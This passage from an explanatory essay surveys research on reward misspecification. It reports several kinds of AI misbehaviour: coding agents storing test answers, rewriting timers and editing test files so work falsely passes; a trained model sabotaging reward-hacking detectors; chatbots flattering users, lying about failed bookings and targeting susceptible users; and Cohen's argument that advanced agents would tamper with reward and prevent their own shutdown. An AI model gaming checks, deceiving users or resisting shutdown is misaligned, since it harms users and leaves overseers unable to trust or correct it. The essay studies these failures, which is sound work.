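| 1 | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 74% | 2.39 | −0.55 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 2.99 | −0.99 |

At λ = 1 the assistant is twice as useful as when it chose at random. By λ = 3 it usually recommends the drug. The measured reward rises throughout, so a designer who watched only that column would have no reason to stop increasing λ. The theorem guarantees only that a useful setting exists for some proxy, which may not be the one the designer has, and it doesn't identify the best λ.

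### Stronger agents, weaker results

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), tested whether real learning agents behave this way. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid, and scored the results with a separate "true" reward. They made the agents more capable mainly by making their neural networks a hundred to ten thousand times larger.

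With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the agents got larger, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, for example, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal included short journey times, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Agents with small networks merged. Above a certain network size, agents learned to stop the car on the slip road, so the motorway traffic never had to slow down but the car's passengers never arrived. Suppose 20 cars could travel at 25 metres a second if the agent's car stayed put, and all 21 would travel at 20 if it merged. Stopping the car would then raise the average speed from 20 to 23.8 metres a second.

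Besides changes to the network, longer training reduced the true reward in Riverraid, after an initial period in which both the measured and true rewards improved. Finer control over acceleration also reduced the true reward in traffic.

In most of the cases of reward hacking that Pan and colleagues studied, the flawed reward and the true one were strongly and positively correlated across the agent's runs. So a designer who checked whether high scores went with good results would usually have approved the flawed reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad behaviour automatically by comparing each agent with a smaller, trusted one, but every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

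The other four rewards caused no such decline. In one version of Riverraid, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks flew better and also scored more points in the ordinary game. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues took the cost of treatment as the true reward. Flawed rewards can evidently still give good results under a good deal of optimisation, but the size of the flaw on paper doesn't show which ones will.

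### Language models from 2025 and 2026

Pan's agents learned only from the simulation and the reward. Language models start with background knowledge, such as what a compiler is for, and in several recent tests stronger models exploited rewards less than weaker ones.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run one set of tests, each of which checked a single feature. A second, hidden set combined these features as a real user would. The researchers measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Stronger models did much better than weaker ones on the hidden tests, but even the strongest scored lower on them than on the visible tests.

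That gap is an imperfect measure, because it also includes failures caused by inability. In one database program, the features worked separately but failed in combination, so the program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits rare. Weaker models may have larger gaps partly because the hidden tests are harder.

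Selecting for a measured score can favour an exploit over a real solution. In one case, a search program prompted a coding agent to write successive versions of a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run, and kept those that did best on the visible tests. One version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. For another, the agent ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a table of 2,900 lines. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected it over the genuine compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests.

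Over successive search steps, the typical gap stayed above zero and the worst gaps often grew. So the effect of making a system "more capable" depends on whether it understands the task better, which produces more genuine solutions, or searches longer against the same tests, which gives it more chances to find a false one.

Other recent work fits this distinction but doesn't settle the matter. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less hacking in larger models, but even the best case, a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward, had a hacking rate of 11.9%. At that size, a reward based on outcomes alone still pushed the models in the wrong direction on average. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tests in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. That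 points to training pressure more than size, but the review calls the evidence suggestive and does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports another sudden change. In its coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models that had also developed a measurable grasp of how the evaluator worked. A designer who had tested only smaller models in that environment would have seen no hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes from researchers about surprising AI behaviour and concludes that large pretrained models have not removed such failures and can make them worse. Because the anecdotes were chosen for being surprising, they can't show how common the failures are.

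In some tasks, a better measure can bear more optimisation. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to meet many conflicting demands at once. The hidden tests exposed the false compiler because the search had never used them. If a designer had selected versions by their hidden scores, the genuine compiler would have won 43 to 0, but those tests would then have become part of the reward, and the designer would have needed new ones to check the next winner.

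## Keeping the agent from altering the measurement

The exams and sensors described so far had errors before the agent began to search. An agent that acts in the world can also create errors, because the instrument that measures its results is part of that world. Byrnes gives an example based on Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant. If "steps taken" means steps registered on a wearable tracker, the assistant can get more reward by taking the tracker from the user and attaching it to a paint shaker.

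If the shaker makes three movements a second and the tracker counts each one as a step, the tracker would register about 259,000 steps a day. At 1 point per 1,000 steps, that earns about 259 points, while neither of the two fitness plans compared earlier scored more than 10. A designer who had checked the tracker against real walks would have found it accurate, because someone was wearing it at the time. The older method of judging actions in advance has a clear advantage here, since an expert who read the plan beforehand would have rejected it at once.

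### Three routes to a higher number

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal diagrams to separate the ways an agent can raise its reward. Each diagram has symbols for the agent's actions, the state of the world and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. Three such chains matter here:

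- action → state of the world → reward
- action → how the sensor's readings relate to the world → reading → reward
- action → the reward function → reward

Designers want the agent to use the top chain, but it can still game the task that way by bringing about a state that the reward function wrongly scores highly. Using either of the other two chains is reward tampering.

| | What the agent changes | Fitness assistant | Coding agent |
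|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming the task | The world, in a way the rule scores wrongly | Has the user walk in circles around the kitchen | Stores the answers to the known tests |
| Altering the sensor | How readings relate to the world | Puts the tracker on a paint shaker | Rewrites the clock that times its program |
| Altering the reward function | The rule that turns readings into reward | Edits the rule to give 1,000 points a step | Replaces the tests with code that always reports success |

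Whether a change counts as tampering depends on the designer's intentions as well as the physical facts. If a robot holds a photograph of a clean room in front of its camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define sensor tampering by what the designer cares about, such as whether the room is clean, and by the range of variation the designer intended. Turning the camera toward another wall is within that range. So a designer has to decide which changes to the instrument are legitimate, as well as what it should measure.

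They illustrate changes to the reward function with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds. The reward at each step is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended values are a = 1 and b = −1, but the program starts with them swapped. The user corrects them if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on two squares that switch a and b between −1 and 1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both to 1 and collect everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would receive 3 points a step, while the intended reward would be 1 − 2 = −1.

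A causal diagram can show that an agent has no reason to tamper with the measurement, but it can't show that an agent will tamper. Even if the chain of arrows exists, the agent may lack the skill to use it. Everitt and colleagues thought most agents of their time lacked that skill.

### The camera and the box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent would use an opportunity to alter the measurement. Michael Cohen explained the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*) with a thought experiment in which the designer has a perfect measure. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number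 as its reward.

The agent has to learn what produces its reward, and at least two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

- The reward equals the number on the box.
- The reward equals the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, past rewards fit both hypotheses equally well. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will then match the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera sees.

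Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the box shows 0.6 every day, the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 1% chance, and the test uses up a day on which it earns nothing. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can show the camera a 1 every day afterwards and gain 0.4 a day. Over N days the expected gain is

0.01 × 0.4 × N = 0.004N

The expected gain exceeds the loss of 0.6 points if N, the number of days the agent plans ahead, is above 150. An agent that plans a week ahead will ignore the question, while one that plans ten years ahead expects to gain 14.6 points for a loss of 0.6.

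So far the agent has only ruined its own reward signal. Cohen and colleagues argue that people who noticed the piece of paper would remove it or switch the agent off, so an agent maximising long-term reward would have to prevent that. Cohen adds that it would keep using resources to make interference less likely, because even a tiny improvement in its chances would raise its expected reward. The researchers wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

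### Six assumptions and the replies to them

The argument depends on six stated assumptions. Cohen defends them in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and describes cases in which they fail.

| Assumption about a very advanced agent | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do | Agents that do well without ever considering where reward comes from |
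| It weighs the costs and benefits of finding out more, and acts on the result | Agents designed to be pessimistic about the unknown, or trained to stay close to human behaviour |
| It has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis | Agents that have seen only a chessboard, for which "I get reward for winning" is far simpler |
| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | Agents that plan only a short way ahead, or have stopped learning |
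| If nobody can rule out in theory that it could take control of its reward, it probably can | Agents sealed in a room with their operator until the task ends |
| It can beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible | A world in which nobody builds agents that capable |

Critics have mainly disputed the first assumption. They argue that training on reward strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, but doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues reward itself. For example, a chess program can become superhuman by trying to win at chess rather than to get reward. Similarly, people learn partly from reward signals in the brain, but most don't devote their lives to triggering them.

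Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to work out what earns reward. For example, an agent might play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its early attempts to find out what scores points. He argues that an agent that has learned to do this in new games will probably do it elsewhere too. He thinks the comparison with people fails because evolution gave them many desires, such as sexual attraction, that they never learned through reward.

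His reply shows that a capable agent must be able to investigate its reward, but not that it will choose its plans by what it finds. Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that it will, though he expects bad outcomes from such agents anyway. The agents he studies evaluate plans with a value function, which can differ from the reward. Many people similarly avoid an addictive drug that would be highly rewarding because they expect it to change what they want. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the reward. An agent might likewise avoid the paint shaker because its value function assigns walks a higher value. The designer can't rely on this, since the same difference could lead the agent to protect a goal nobody intended. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matched the reward only in training.

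Cohen also calculates at least a 39% chance of catastrophe, using estimates he deliberately made generous to the optimists. Of the 61 percentage points left for survival, 48 come from governments or other groups stopping people from building such agents, 3 from nobody being careless, and 10 from the chance that every dangerously advanced agent breaks at least one of the argument's assumptions. These are one person's guesses, and the total depends more on his view of politics than on the argument about reward.

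The first four assumptions matter most to someone designing a reward, because an agent can make its reward useless without defeating anybody. A fitness assistant could do so by moving the tracker to a paint shaker.

### Coding agents and their tests

Tampering is easiest to observe in programming, because the agent, its work and the tests often share a computer. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. In one, METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, and o3 rewrote the timer to show a fast result whatever the true speed.

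METR found such behaviour in 39 of o3's 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. It suggested that the rates differed because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. METR also asked o3 ten times whether such a strategy matched the user's intentions, and all ten answers were no. Since o3 could identify the problem when asked, better instructions about the goal would not necessarily have prevented the behaviour.

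These were evaluations, in which the model was no longer learning and received no reward. They show that it tended to raise scores by illegitimate means, but they can't show which training rewards produced that tendency or whether the model had tampered with tests during training.

Cheating is also hard to count when a model might have found an honest solution. In *ImpossibleBench* (October 2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini avoided this problem by giving models tasks that no honest solution could pass. They took programming problems from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test requires it to return 5 for 2 and 2. In a harsher version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5 for the same input. The researchers told the models to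 follow the instructions if the tests conflicted with them, so every pass counted as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible SWE-bench tasks in which a single expected answer was wrong, so passing required cheating. Some models edited the test files. Others left the files alone but changed what "equal" meant in the program, or counted calls to a function so that it could return different answers to the same input. In the version with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases. Letting models stop and report a problem reduced GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%.

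The design measures how readily models cheat under unusual pressure, so the 76% figure does not estimate how often GPT-5 cheats on ordinary work. But real test suites do contain mistakes, and if a model satisfies a wrong test without mentioning the mistake, the programmer loses the chance to fix it.

Cheating now also makes a model's capability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored cheating, and more testing would not remove the need to decide what counts as success.

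Agents that have no direct access to the scorer can also try to learn about it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. METR concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A designer might tolerate some cheating on tests if it affected only the tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether it does. They gave a language model extra documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own model training, choosing tasks on which those methods worked. One method was to end the program early with the signal that normally means success, before any test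 could fail.

At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse in evaluations that had nothing to do with passing tests. It cooperated with fictional criminals and reasoned about harmful goals, although nobody had rewarded it for either. Training on a flawed measurement also led the model to interfere with work on better ones. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

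After ordinary training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversations like those used in that training, but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Changing the instructions during reinforcement learning did much more. The researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique they call inoculation prompting. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. They argue that the model had previously associated cheating with badly behaved systems and so became more like one in general, whereas cheating with permission didn't imply bad behaviour.

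The study doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the methods of cheating and picked tasks that allowed them. Inoculation doesn't fix the flawed reward, and a model that cheats with permission still writes programs that don't work. Inoculation limits the harm from loopholes the designer has missed, but the designer still has to protect the tests.

### Protecting the instrument

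The obvious protection is to put the instrument out of the agent's reach. A programmer can store the tests on another computer, and a fitness company can use a tracker that locks to the wrist. This works as long as the agent can't get around the barrier. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working against increasingly capable agents.

Using a separate sensor for the reward can even strengthen the agent's reason to tamper. If a robot navigates with the same camera that supplies its reward, it will bump into furniture when it covers the lens. Everitt and colleagues point out that a robot with a separate reward camera can cover that camera and still see where it is going.

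Several independent instruments are harder to falsify than one. Suppose an agent has a one in ten chance of falsifying the step counter unnoticed, and the same chance with a heart-rate monitor and a set of scales. If the three attempts are independent, it succeeds at all three once in a thousand tries. But if all three instruments send their readings through one phone app, the agent only has to alter the app, and its chance of success depends on how hard that is to do unnoticed. The designer therefore has to check for shared parts at every step between the user's body and the reward.

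Held-out checks, like the hidden tests that exposed the false compiler, catch different problems. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made models worse at ordinary versions of the tasks, because models, like programmers, use test results to find their mistakes. Giving models read-only access to the tests kept more of the benefit of having them and prevented changes to the files, but models could still write code to fit a test they had identified as wrong.

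Occasional inspections can discourage tampering if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the paint shaker brings an extra 250 points a day and someone inspects the tracker on one day in fifty. Tampering stops paying when

0.02 × penalty > 0.98 × 250

so the penalty has to exceed 12,250 points. If the inspector notices only half of all tampering, it has to exceed 24,750. The calculation also assumes that the penalty reaches the agent. An agent that has replaced its reward function will receive whatever the new function gives it.

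Designers can also train a detector to recognise tampering and withhold the reward. Cohen considers a simple version, in which people cover the camera during training and press a button to mark those rewards as invalid. This rules out the hypothesis that reward always equals the number the camera records, but not the hypothesis that reward equals that number unless someone presses the button. He thinks enough such examples might make the unwanted hypothesis too complicated for an agent to consider, and wants researchers to investigate this. A detector has a similar weakness, because training against it discourages only the tampering it recognises. Byrnes expects programmers to remove the visible warning signs in this way and then conclude that they have solved the problem.

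Everitt and colleagues prefer to design agents that have no reason to tamper. Against changes to the reward function, they propose that the agent score all its future plans by the function it has now. At time k, it maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

where S is the state of the world at each later step and Θₖ is the present reward function. An ordinary agent would use whichever function is in force at each later step, so it could profit from changing that function. This agent gains nothing by editing tomorrow's rule, because today's rule judges the plan. Some versions would, however, try to protect today's rule from the designer's corrections. Cohen thinks this kind of tampering is a phantom problem for an agent that plans with a model of the world and receives its reward function as known code, since it has no need to treat the code as something it could change. That doesn't help with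 a coding agent that receives only the verdict of its tests and has to learn what produces it.

One proposal is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world. If an assistant puts the user's step tracker on a paint shaker, the tracker may register 259,000 steps, but the assistant has every reason to believe that the user is still on the sofa, so a reward based on that belief would not rise. The designer then needs a program that can read the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the assistant stores a 90% confidence that the user has walked as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After further training it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and a program that still read the pair in the old order would start rewarding days on the sofa. The assistant also needs some reliable evidence about walking, or it will have no accurate belief for the program to read.

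Cohen objects that this would require designers to write a perfect model of the world by hand and give it to the agent, which nobody can do. Everitt and colleagues require only a learned model whose contents the reward function can interpret, and they leave it to experiments to show whether such a reward can be built. Until then, the designer of a fitness assistant can more easily keep it from handling the tracker at all, but then the assistant also can't help when the strap comes loose.

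## When the measured result is a person's reaction

Silver and Sutton count likes, sales, pleasure and pain among their grounded signals. Unlike a thermometer reading, these signals depend on what a person believes, feels or wants, so an agent can raise them by changing the person. A company can make a step tracker harder to tamper with by locking it to the user's wrist, but it has no similar way to keep an assistant from influencing the user's opinion of that assistant.

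Suppose an AI travel assistant's reward is the rating, from 1 to 5, that each customer gives it. The assistant can raise its rating by finding a better flight, but also by claiming that an ordinary flight was a bargain, complimenting the customer, or persuading them over several trips that comfort doesn't matter.

A designer who rewards a person's reaction has to decide whether the reaction is the goal or only evidence of something else. If a headache hurts less because the assistant has calmed the patient down, the lower pain rating is correct, since less pain was the goal. Here, calming the patient changes the pain itself, unlike holding a match to a thermometer, which raises the reading without heating the room. If a patient worries less about a lump because the assistant called it harmless, the lower worry rating is good news only if the lump really is harmless.

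Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to force people to give positive feedback, or to modify them to show more signs of happiness. The cases researchers and companies have documented so far are milder and mostly involve flattery and false claims.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

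OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and gets a thumbs-up 90% of the time. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and the ratings have a weight of w, the flattering answer wins when

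0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.6w

which happens once w exceeds about 0.67. The ratings may still be useful for most answers, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a trial with a small group of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the version. But the trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, which flattery tends to raise.

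OpenAI published no measurements with this account and called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and the company thinks each change may have contributed to the flattery. The account therefore doesn't show how much of it came from the ratings.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of ratings alone in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations and a second language model rated them as the user would. The researchers then trained the first model towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

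They used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, users described a harmful habit they were tempted to continue, and rewarded encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error.
- In advice conversations, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- In political conversations, users gave an opinion and asked for the model's view.

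The model had already been through safety training and rarely behaved badly at first, but within a few rounds it learned to do so in all four settings. It told customers that failed bookings had succeeded. It left out the risks of smoking, because simulated users who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues concede that this last setting is unrealistic.

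They also thought it unrealistic that every user in the therapy conversations would reward encouragement. So they created two kinds of user, with background notes that the model could read. The notes implied that the first kind were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and that the second kind made their own decisions. Only the first kind rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the notes didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

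An invented example shows why this is hard to notice. Of 1,000 users, 20 are susceptible. Good advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones. Encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 20% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones.

| What the assistant does | Thumbs-up from 980 ordinary users | Thumbs-up from 20 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone well | 784 | 6 | 790 |
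| Encourages everyone | 196 | 18 | 214 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Targeting susceptible users earns the most reward. A company watching the average would see satisfaction rise from 79% to about 80% and think it was a modest improvement. A reviewer who read 100 conversations at random would have a 13% chance of finding none that involved a susceptible user.

Standard tests didn't help much either. On public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as before training, and the models trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference. Adding safety examples, until they made up as much as 75% of the training data, improved test scores but did little to stop the behaviour in therapy conversations.

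Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk customers out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filtering model had more trouble identifying this as harmful.

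The users were simulated, and the researchers' instructions determined what they would reward, so the experiments can't show how common such users are. But they show that a model can find a small group of users if its members rate differently from others and the conversation contains clues to who they are. Paid raters are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

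### Training for sales, votes and likes

Companies often care less about ratings than about what people do next. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 people with different personalities, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred.

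The researchers compared two training methods. One trained the model on the version that most of the audience chose. The other also trained it to predict what each member of the audience had thought of the two versions. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about new products, candidates and events for unwanted behaviour. The second method gave these rates:

| Unwanted behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
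|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, while the news article reported at least 78.

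The study's headline figures sound more dramatic than the table. Its abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, but that figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's rate fell by 29% under the same training. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the detailed results show that these figures come from different training methods.

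It is also unclear whether the false claims caused the extra sales. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by about 40%, but its share of sales against the untrained version rose by only half a percentage point. Llama gained about 6 points of sales with a much smaller relative rise in misrepresentation. Even Llama's small rise could matter at scale, since it would mean about 3,200 more misleading pitches in every million.

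To check the simulated audience against people, El and Zou asked human participants which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. Their answers don't show whether they would still be pleased once the product arrived. A shop can count actual sales exactly, but a sale happens before the buyer has used the product.

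### A feed ranked by engagement

Social media companies were ranking posts by predicted reactions long before these experiments. In 2023, Twitter ranked posts using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the posts this ranking selected with those in a chronological feed.

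In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten latest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order. Since each person judged posts from both feeds, differences between people couldn't explain the results.

The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Asked whether they wanted to see posts like these, participants rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political posts lower, by 0.18. Engagement was thus a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and ranking political posts by it favoured ones they wanted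 less.

Using a feed for weeks may change someone's politics, though reading twenty posts is unlikely to. In an experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, 2026), researchers randomly assigned active American users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and shifted political opinion in a conservative direction, with no detectable effect on partisanship. For example, the share of people who prioritized issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime, rose by 4.7 percentage points. Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the change. The University of St.Gallen attributes this to users continuing to follow accounts they had found through the algorithm.

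Some of these users may like the new feed better because their opinions have changed. That makes it hard to say whether the feed served them well.

### Which version of the person should judge?

Suppose an assistant changes what someone wants, and the person is then satisfied. Their earlier self might have objected. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add this possibility to the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning. They write the person's reward for a course of events as

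Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where s is the state of the world, a is the agent's action and θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ. Before anyone can add up the rewards, someone has to decide which θ to use for each step.

One of their examples concerns Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob dislikes this and gives it −100. Once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he gives the same recommendation +100. Doing nothing earns 0 and leaves his original preferences alone. Over five days, the possible judges disagree:

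| Who judges all five days | Value of showing conspiracies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 5 × (−100) = −500 | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he is on each day | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | Show them |
| Bob as he is at the end | 5 × 100 = 500 | Show them |
| Bob as he would be if he were well informed | Depends on who describes this Bob | Unsettled |

Most people would side with the original Bob. But suppose the recommendation is a conversation in Spanish, and Bob is a shy student who dreads speaking until he has done it once and then enjoys it. Many people would now side with the later Bob, even though the numbers could be the same. Carroll and colleagues also make the general point that retelling an example with the same mathematics can change which answer seems right.

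Always trusting the earlier preferences also causes problems. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have to keep him a conspiracy theorist, even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues also borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. An assistant that served his original ambition would keep him writing poetry and make him miserable.

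Idealised preferences avoid these problems only if somebody can say what they are. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including one under which the agent acts only if the person would prefer the action to inaction in every state of mind they could reach. This rule protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, but it also prevents the tutor from pushing the shy student. They find that each of the eight rules either permits unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful.

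### When later and independent checks work

Supporters of grounded rewards can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that instant ratings are only one kind of human reaction. Designers can also use later reports, independent surveys and measures of what happened to the person. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. How well these checks work depends on what the agent has changed.

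Waiting works well when the person will eventually discover that their belief is false, as it did in the simulated shop. If an assistant claims to have booked a flight, the designer can immediately look up the booking in the airline's system, which flattery can't influence. But the owner of a watch case may never learn that it isn't silicone, so somebody has to check the sales pitch against the product.

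Waiting also helps when flattery produces a good mood that soon wears off. If the agent has changed the person's preferences, though, waiting may make things worse. Carroll and colleagues contrast Bob's case with clickbait, which attracts a user at first but makes them trust the recommendations less. A system will choose clickbait if it counts only today's reaction, but not if it also counts the following weeks. A system that adds up Bob's daily reactions has no reason to show him conspiracy theories if it counts only one day. Over two days, the total is the same whether or not it shows them. Over three or more, the total is higher if it does, so counting a longer period rewards the system for changing Bob's preferences.

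An independent survey worked on Twitter because the ranking algorithm had not been trained to improve the survey answers, and because participants judged individual posts instead of the service as a whole. Using those answers as the reward would solve only part of the problem. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the posts people said they wanted, it contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the reader's existing views.

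Measuring effects can catch harm that nobody reports, if the designer has a comparison group and looks at the right people. Suppose a company randomly gives some smokers who want to quit a new chatbot and others an old one. With the old one, 30% are still smoking a year later. The new one raises that rate to 80% among the 2% of users who are susceptible and changes nothing for the rest, so the overall rate is 31%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the company would need about 33,000 people in each group. If it can identify the susceptible users and compare them separately, it would need only 15 of them in each group, the number it could expect to find among 750 users. The background notes that let the model target these people could also help the company find them.

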